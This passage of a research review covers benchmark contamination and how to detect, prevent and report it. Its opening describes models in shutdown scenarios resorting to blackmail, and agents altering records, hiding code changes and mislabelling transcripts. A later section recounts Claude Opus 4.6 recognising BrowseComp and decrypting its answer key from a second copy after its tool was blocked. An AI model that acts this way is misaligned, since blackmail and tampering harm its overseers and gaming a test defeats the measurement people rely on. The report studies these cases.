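The same problem arises when a developer trains a model to pass a test of its behaviour. Anthropic uses several fictional scenarios to test whether a model will do something harmful to achieve its goals, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios with a similar structure.

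The researchers first generated about 10,000 examples in which the model doesn't take the harmful option. Training on these reduced the misbehaviour rate across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

The improvement didn't extend to a broader automated assessment that used different situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this sort of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them.

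A different dataset worked better. In its conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, which is quite unlike the test. Training on three million tokens of this data matched the result that had taken about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the broader assessment.

The advice data may have done better partly because Claude had rewritten each response to fit the principles that Anthropic sets out for its models, and not only because the data didn't resemble the test. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, slightly worse than after the first round of test-like training. Rewriting the test-like examples in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

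Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Sonnet 4.5 scored near-perfectly but still misbehaved elsewhere, so the test can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog have since used new simulated settings, where they found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

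## Can leakage be detected from the trained model alone?

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can usually examine only the finished model. They can prompt it and read its output, and if its parameters are public, they can also calculate the probability it assigns to any text. These methods have proved that some models trained on test items, but they are much worse at showing that a model didn't. Scores alone are little help in detecting a leak, since even the developers of Soofi S watched its GPQA score climb without suspecting one.

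### Letting a model write past its answer

Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples followed by a new question. The model continues the text, and a program cuts it off after the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* removed the cut-off and let four public base models keep writing on 20 benchmarks. A base model would be expected to continue with another question in the same format, but some of these models wrote actual questions from the test set, with the correct answers, although the prompts contained none of them.

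An item counts as leaked only if the model writes the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. For a programming task, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different program that passes the tests doesn't count. The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing, but a paraphrase is not a match.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
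|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

The Anti-Hack score is the benchmark score recalculated with every leaked item marked wrong. Baidu's ERNIE model falls from first place to last on this measure.

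ERNIE's output shows that it was almost certainly trained on test questions. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, it wrote 15 more in the order of the test set, and 14 matched completely. ERNIE and MiMo also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a HumanEval task about fruit, which is unlikely to result from luck or skill. However, HumanEval has been on the public web since 2021, so the copied misspelling doesn't show whether a developer added the test deliberately or collected it along with other web pages.

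The Anti-Hack score is deliberately harsh. ERNIE recited 80.1% of GSM8K, so its Anti-Hack score there can't exceed 19.9%, however good it is at arithmetic. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions it didn't recite and 92% of those it did, so the leak may not have raised its score much. On GPQA the figures are 50% and 76%. The other three models scored 48–51% on the whole of GPQA, which suggests that the leak accounts for most of ERNIE's lead. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because ERNIE may have trained on questions that it didn't recite.

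Some matches also occur without leakage. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. Each of the four models produced 12.6–14.4% of the test this way, and the researchers don't treat this as evidence of leakage. They still deduct these items from the Anti-Hack averages, and the items account for over a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

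This test would miss paraphrased synthetic data. A model trained on the reworded version of Janet's question might reproduce the farmer's daily takings, which wouldn't match anything in GSM8K. A different reference answer alone can also prevent a match. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval, but some of its reference solutions differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, yet only 6.1% count as leaked under the strict rule.

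Exact copies in generated data could escape this test too. Developers usually shuffle generated tasks, so a model is less likely to learn that one test question follows another. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the model based on its own responses, so the model may never learn to write out the questions. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data might therefore leave no trace that this test could detect.

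### Rules that the task never states

Agent benchmarks often grade a model's work with hidden tests, some of which check details that the instructions don't mention. A model that knows such a detail may have learned it in training. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported such knowledge in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the summary in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the model stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

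The researchers who studied recitation repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated at least one hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for K3. When the researchers wrote the start of the models' reasoning to make the models list their instructions, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving each voice's pitch range, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

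K3 is a useful comparison because it shares a base with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newer model as a post-trained version of K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot says it gave the newer model substantially more reinforcement learning. The knowledge therefore probably came from this later training, although outsiders can't tell which data supplied it.

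Guesswork could explain some of these results. Textbooks on harmony give standard vocal ranges, and a model that has to list its instructions may make up plausible ones. The automatic judge that did the counting found hidden rules on 6 tasks even for K3. More reinforcement learning might also make a model better at predicting what a grader rewards. But a sensible guess should change when the instructions change, so the edited task is the strongest evidence of memory.

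Unlike recitation, this method could detect paraphrased training tasks. If a generator rewords the harmony task but keeps its checker, the vocal ranges stay the same, and a model can learn them.

OpenAI found similar evidence in its own model. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark with 500 tasks, each based on a real bug fix in a public Python project. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 18.8%, they required features that the description left out.

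A flawed task of this kind can expose a leak, because a model that solves it probably has information from elsewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter named "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

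As part of an audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend 15 turns per task trying to get details of the benchmark out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could see the reference fix, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identifier alone. This proves that the models had been exposed to the material, but the audit doesn't say how many tasks each could recall. The fixes are also in the projects' public code, so a model could have learned them without training on the benchmark itself, though its score would be poor evidence of ability either way.

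OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where no model could reproduce a complete fix. It withdrew that recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). As in SWE-bench Verified, some of the broken tasks had hidden tests that enforced unstated requirements, so a model that remembered those requirements could gain an advantage.

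### Changed and newly written items

If a model has memorised a benchmark, its score should fall when the items change. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which applies this idea to DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. They altered the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%.

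The altered tasks may simply be harder, since the extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and the replication includes no check on difficulty. The two models' scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 points, which are too similar to distinguish with 89 tasks. Similar drops would be expected if the changes made the tasks harder for all models, but also if both models had trained on similar data.

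As with chance repeats, a comparison model can help separate memory from difficulty. Its training should have ended before the original tasks existed, and its abilities should be similar to those of the other models, since a weaker model may find the same change more difficult. If it loses only four points, something other than difficulty probably explains the roughly ten additional points the other models lose.

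In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K with new questions. They tried to make it equally difficult by matching features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people answered correctly. Some families of models did worse on the new questions, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both tests. This suggests that the new questions weren't much harder, which makes leakage a more plausible explanation for the other models' lower scores.

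A model's particular mistakes can be better evidence of leakage than the size of the drop. If a model answers Omar's question about hens with $18, the answer to Janet's question, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. A model that follows an old rule after the task has changed makes the same kind of mistake.

A model that does well on new test items may still have trained on imitations of the benchmark. The model that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on half of MuSR improved about as much on the other half, so its score would probably have dropped little or not at all on a newly written replica. An outsider who suspects such inflation needs a control benchmark that tests the same ability in a different form.

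### Tests based on probability

For each token in a text, a language model calculates a probability given the tokens before it. The loss of a text with T tokens is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

A model usually assigns a low loss to text that it has memorised, but it also assigns a low loss to anything predictable, such as a list of the months. Researchers have proposed several corrections:

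- Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, because an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model didn't expect.
- The zlib test compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. This partly corrects for repetitive writing.
- CoDeC measures how the probabilities change when the prompt also includes other examples from the same dataset. These examples should help with an unfamiliar dataset but add little to one that the model has memorised.

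All these tests need the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a version of the last idea that needs only the model's output. They give the model the beginning of a document and ask for the next token, with and without extracts from three similar documents. They do this at up to 16 positions per document, chosen where its wording overlaps with the extracts. At some positions the extracts correct a wrong prediction, and at others they spoil a right one. The score is the share of these changes that are harmful:

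score = spoiled / (corrected + spoiled)

For example, Pythia-410M, a small open model, was trained on a collection of patents. In one document from that collection, extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 0.85. In a 2025 patent, too recent for the model to have seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

Lau and colleagues compared the tests on 11 base models whose training data is known. They set each test's threshold to flag about 5% of the datasets the models hadn't seen. Each count in the table is a number of model-dataset pairs.

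| Test | Unseen datasets wrongly flagged | Seen datasets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 11 of 179 | 21 of 129 |
| Min-K% | 10 of 179 | 16 of 129 |
| zlib | 9 of 179 | 26 of 129 |
| CoDeC | 9 of 179 | 110 of 129 |
| Lau and colleagues' audit | 9 of 179 | 116 of 129 |

The audit's 90% detection rate applies only to whole datasets, with scores averaged over about 100 documents. For single documents, it detects about 17% of those the model has seen, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of those the model hasn't seen. It therefore can't establish whether a particular test question leaked. Even for whole datasets, an auditor who checks 20 benchmarks that a model has never seen should expect to wrongly flag one.

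Most of the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, so a test could do well by recognising recent writing. A simple classifier could partly separate the two groups without using the models, with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. The audit scored 0.95. Lau and colleagues therefore trained models on randomly chosen datasets, which removes the connection with age. The audit's AUROC fell to 0.86, still well above chance. In another check, they trained Pythia-410M on either GSM8K or MBPP. The benchmark it had trained on scored above 0.5, and the other scored below 0.1.

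A high score on this audit shows that a dataset resembles the training data, but not that the model trained on the test items. A model trained on thousands of imitations of GSM8K questions, or on GSM8K's official training questions, may also gain little from seeing more examples.

The audit didn't work on current commercial models. For Kimi K2.6, Wikipedia text that the model had very probably trained on scored 0.49, and Reddit posts from 2026 scored 0.46. With Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, about 93% of the replies without extracts were in an assistant's voice instead of continuing the document, so the scores were a poor measure of memory. Lau and colleagues also point out that strong models predict familiar kinds of text so well that the extracts have few mistakes to correct. They accept that this kind of evidence can't prove a developer used specific data.

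### Later training can weaken the evidence

A test that detects a leak at one stage of training may miss it later. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* trained models on half the questions from six benchmarks and tried ten methods of telling the two halves apart. At first, several probability tests worked moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.73, and a method that compares against a second model reached 0.89. After further training, the evidence weakened considerably, but the scores stayed inflated. One model still averaged five points more than a version trained only on clean data.

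With some stronger models, most of the methods were close to guessing from the start. Training on half of a benchmark made these models more confident about similar questions in the other half, so there was little difference to detect. Newly written items have the same problem when training improves performance on a whole type of question.

This can happen even when developers aren't hiding anything, because most models go through several stages of training. It doesn't always happen, though, as Lau and colleagues could still detect pretraining data after later training in most of the open models they checked. The two results don't conflict, because the models Lau and colleagues checked had seen the data much earlier and the later training was different.

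### What the results can prove

Long word-for-word recitation proves that a model saw the test items in training, because arbitrary details such as a misspelling have no other plausible source. Knowledge of a hidden rule comes close to proof if the rule is arbitrary and the model follows it even when that contradicts its instructions, but an expert could guess many hidden rules. Lower scores on altered items and results from probability tests are good reasons to ask a developer to search the training data, but they are too weak to support an accusation on their own.

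A negative result is stronger evidence when the test catches more of the real leaks. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a model was trained on a benchmark, and uses a test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the test catches 90% of leaks, as the audit did for older open models, a negative result lowers the chance to about 10%. If it catches only 10% of leaks, the chance falls only to 49%. None of these studies measured the detection rate for paraphrased tasks in a current commercial model, and most of the tests look for the benchmark's original wording. A negative result for such a model therefore can't establish that its developer kept the benchmark out of training.

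## What should benchmark makers and training teams do and report?

Benchmark makers can make it harder for test items to reach training data, but they can't see the data, so they depend on training teams to check whether any got in. Training teams can check only if they know what the test items are, which depends on the benchmark makers.

### Markers in the test file

Some benchmark makers put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their files, but it works only if developers search for it. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* points out that the string doesn't stop a developer who wants the test in the training data. A model that writes out the string has almost certainly trained on a marked file.

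Canaries can also fail when everyone is honest. The marker is attached to the whole file, so it is lost when someone posts a single question on a forum or a teacher model paraphrases the question. A team that generates tasks should therefore search its seed files for canaries.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a way to put a marker in the wording of test questions. A language model rephrases the questions while favouring certain "green" tokens, and the benchmark maker can later test whether a trained model has picked up that preference. The rephrasing did little harm to the benchmarks, as models generally scored about the same even when 80% of the tokens were green. But a teacher model that paraphrases a question probably removes most of the watermark, because it chooses its own words.

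### Encryption and split labels

In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) urged benchmark makers to encrypt their test files. A model can't learn anything useful from an encrypted file that a web crawler downloads, but anyone with the key can still run the test. The protection ends if someone publishes the decrypted items or leaves the key where others can find it.

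Claude Opus 4.6 found such a key while Anthropic was testing it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder reports that the model went through a list of known benchmarks to identify the one it was taking. It found the encryption method and the key in BrowseComp's public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all the answers.

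Claude Opus 4.6 rarely took BrowseComp answers from benchmark material. According to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, it did so in 11 cases, mostly from papers and blog posts, and used decryption in two. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran those 11 problems again, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. The model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

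The incident took place during a test, but an agent that collects seed material from the web for training data may have the same tools, so a developer can't assume that it is unable to read an encrypted benchmark. Benchmark makers can at least keep the decryption key out of public code. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly suggests that developers could share solutions only on request or protect them against automated scraping.

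Labeling splits correctly takes much less work. If GPQA's only split had been labeled "test", the Soofi S program, which chose splits by name, would presumably have skipped it. A correct label doesn't help once somebody uploads a copy under another name.

### Private test sets

The owner of a private test set keeps the items and runs the models. In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, for example, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data the developers haven't seen and publishes the results. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video, and NIST planned to begin testing in summer 2026. NIST warns that results on new data may not be similar, because the programme still has few tasks.

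Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes. Because OpenAI's engineers could read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, OpenAI could estimate that about 30% of them were broken. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, includes ways to audit a hidden dataset but concedes that the audits may miss problems.

Secrecy also can't stop a developer from imitating a known format. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions, answers or both private, but warns that training on a benchmark's format can still raise scores.

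Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. The researchers compared the highest score, s₁, with the fifth highest, s₅, and divided the gap by an estimate of its standard error:

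R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five best models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread apart. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, it was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of keeping benchmarks private, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study also looked at each benchmark only once, so it didn't measure how fast any of them had become saturated.

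More importantly, saturation and leakage are different problems. Suppose five models all score 80% on a 1,000-item benchmark, which gives a saturation index of 1. If one of them then trains on the test and reaches 95%, the index falls to 0.03, so the leak makes the benchmark look less saturated. A private benchmark can also become saturated without a leak, because the models have learned the skill. The result suggests that secrecy won't keep a benchmark useful forever, but it isn't a reason to publish the test items.

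Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and size predicted saturation more consistently than secrecy did. The size result comes partly from how they calculated their saturation index. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculated the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n. With top scores of 90% and 86%, the index is 0.79 for a test of 1,000 items and 0.47 for one of 10,000. By the usual calculation, the four-point gap on the 1,000-item test is 2.8 standard errors, which most researchers would consider a real difference.

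### Renewing the test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly, rotating hidden subsets, and setting rules in advance for when to retire a benchmark. A model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended, but it may still have trained on imitations of older questions.

Replacement benchmarks can quickly lose their usefulness. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Replacing test items also makes scores from different years hard to compare unless someone runs the older models on the new items. Each new version also gives training teams another set of items to search for.

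### Checking against a test that developers can't see

Developers can't search their training data for items from a private test set, because they don't have those items. The test's owner can run the search for them, using embeddings and a judge to look for paraphrases as well as copies. But the developer would have to hand over its training data, and if the owner returned a list of matching training tasks, the developer would learn what some of the test items are. It is safer for the owner to return only the number of matches, or to score the model without the matched items.

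The owner could instead publish a hash of each test item, and developers could discard any training task with the same hash. This catches exact copies but misses paraphrases. It also catches equivalent tasks if both sides first convert them to the same canonical form. Publishing hashes also reveals the test if there are few possible items. For example, there are only about a million three-digit additions, so anyone could hash them all on a laptop in seconds and identify the ones in the test.

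For program-generated puzzles, the benchmark maker could assign puzzles by hash and publish the rule along with the program that computes canonical forms. If all the test items had hashes ending in 00 to 04, developers could discard every puzzle in that range. They would lose about 5% of their data without learning which of the discarded puzzles are in the test.

Cryptographic methods might eventually allow a fuller search. In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data its owners don't want to share. They will study how to evaluate models when the data, the models or the benchmarks have to stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention searching for overlap, but that is a natural use for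 the same methods.

### A procedure for the training team

Suppose a team wants to train a model on 100,000 logic puzzles and then test it on a public benchmark of 1,000 puzzles. A language model writes the training puzzles from seed examples, and a program checks that each has exactly one solution.

1. Approve the seed sources. The team has 2,000 seeds from three collections and traces each collection to its original publication. One collection, with 600 puzzles labelled "train", turns out to be a translation of the benchmark, so the team rejects all of it. A text filter could have missed every one of these puzzles. But this step can't find a few stray test items in a collection that is otherwise sound.
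2. Keep the test items away from the people and models that write the generator. One employee holds the test file and runs the checks. Everyone else works from the benchmark's published description, and the coding agents have no web access. Otherwise, somebody could turn test puzzles into templates with new clues and answers, and later filters might pass the results because none of them copies a test item. The team also studies the model's errors on a separate set of puzzles, because using benchmark errors to choose training data would let information about the test into the generator.
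3. Filter the seeds. The team compares the other 1,400 seeds with the test and finds five copies. Each seed will produce about 71 puzzles, so these five would have led to about 357 rewritten ones. If a later filter caught 80% of those, about 71 would remain. It's much easier to remove the five originals.
4. Filter the outputs. Canonical forms reveal chance collisions, and a search with a judge finds test puzzles that the language model has reproduced from memory. Neither problem is visible in the seeds. To measure the filter's recall, the team plants 200 altered test items, and the filter finds 180, or 90%. It also finds 45 real leaks, which suggests that there were about 50 and that five remain. This estimate is too low if real leaks are harder to find than the planted ones.
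5. Recheck the final mixture. The puzzles join five million other training examples, among which the team finds 300 test puzzles in a dataset that a colleague downloaded. None of the earlier steps covered that dataset. The team checks the data exactly as the training program reads it, so it would also notice if the program loaded an old, unfiltered file.
6. Recheck when a benchmark joins the list. Six months later, the team decides to report a second benchmark, whose items nobody has searched for. It searches its archived training data and finds 12 of the 500 items. It can't take them out of the trained model, but it can report the score without them. This is possible only because the team kept the data.

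In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used some of these measures when testing how much models can learn from 11 physics textbooks. Their test set included 88 problems from the same textbooks. They cut those problems and their solutions from the training text, including entries in answer keys, and then searched for word-for-word remnants. That search could have missed the same exercise worded differently in another of the textbooks.

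Another 90 problems came from physics and astronomy olympiads. To check that the textbooks contained enough to solve them, a teacher model wrote hints for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The teacher had access to the solutions, so the researchers checked the hints for answers using fixed rules and a separate review. If a hint failed, the teacher rewrote it up to twice, and the researchers then used the rules to clean up the last attempt.

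The researchers also left out problems that Qwen3-8B could already solve reliably, which removed many that it might have memorised. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same problems, but we can't tell from this filter what that model had memorised.

### What to report with a score

A reader needs enough information to judge both the filter and the score. For the imaginary project, the report could look like this:

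| What to state | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and thresholds | Canonical forms; the 20 closest training puzzles to each test item; the judge's name and prompt | Other people can repeat the search |
| Measured error rates | Found 180 of 200 planted leaks; wrongly flagged 2 of 1,000 clean puzzles | A count of removed items means little without them |
| Items removed | 5 seeds, 45 generated puzzles and 300 downloaded ones, matching 320 test items | Readers can see where the leaks came from |
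| Residual overlap | About 5 generated puzzles | No filter finds everything |
| Scores with and without overlapping items | 62.0% on all 1,000 items; 61.0% on the 680 without a match | Any missed copies are more likely to concern the other 320 |
| Control benchmark | Training added 12 points on the benchmark and 7 on another puzzle test | Up to 5 points of the gain may be specific to the benchmark |

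Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an "audit trail". It would include leakage checks, a second score on any cleaner subset, and an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed and what unstated requirements its tests enforce. Leaks and faulty tests can both distort a score, and the audit trail would help readers tell them apart.

### What developers disclose

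*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had reported overlap for only nine of 30 models. They had released the training data for four of these under open licences, so anyone could measure the overlap. For the other five, the developers had published their overlap statistics and the methods behind them.

Some recent reports give much more detail. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* includes the thresholds, the judge's recall on planted leaks, and the number of samples removed. The *K2-Horizon* report gives the number of matches its search found and states that the search can't find paraphrases.

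Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has two paragraphs on decontamination, which give no error rates or counts. The card reports corrections better. A dated list at the front includes the BrowseComp change and a drop from 53.1% to 53.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, made after an improved check found three more cases of cheating.

The card also says that the model trained on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks but had no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. This helps readers compare its private-test scores of 94% on ARC-AGI-1 and 69% on ARC-AGI-2. The separation is incomplete, though, because most of ARC-AGI-2's public training tasks came from ARC-AGI-1.

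Other disclosures are too vague to use. Ganhotra cites a note in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement about "evidence of memorization" on SWE-bench Pro, and a footnote in which Anthropic says its checks flagged some SWE-bench problems for Claude Opus 4.7. A warning like this doesn't help readers much unless it gives the number of affected problems and a score that excludes them.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, but Ganhotra notes that the company disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how it had vetted them. Even when a company keeps a test private, the people who train its models may be able to see it.

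Developers have a reason to disclose little about contamination, because a team that searches carefully will find more leaks than one that uses only a 13-gram filter, so its data may look more contaminated. Reporting the measured error rates of each team's detection method makes the comparison fairer, because readers can see that the 13-gram filter would have missed most paraphrases.

### Official requirements

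The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an official requirement. Its safety chapter covers models that could pose systemic risks, meaning serious, large-scale risks. Companies that sign it commit to evaluating those risks with scientifically valid methods. The code lists ways to demonstrate validity, including keeping test data out of training by, for example, using separate splits and respecting canary strings.

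This commitment covers only evaluations of systemic risk, so it wouldn't normally apply to a GSM8K score in a product announcement. The code also doesn't ask companies to publish overlap figures. They have to document their evaluations for the EU's AI Office, but they publish a summary only if it's needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Signing is optional too. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

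In January 2026, the US agency NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The international network's guidance builds on that draft but is for outside evaluators, who usually can't inspect the training data. None of these documents requires developers to publish how much of a benchmark is in their training data.
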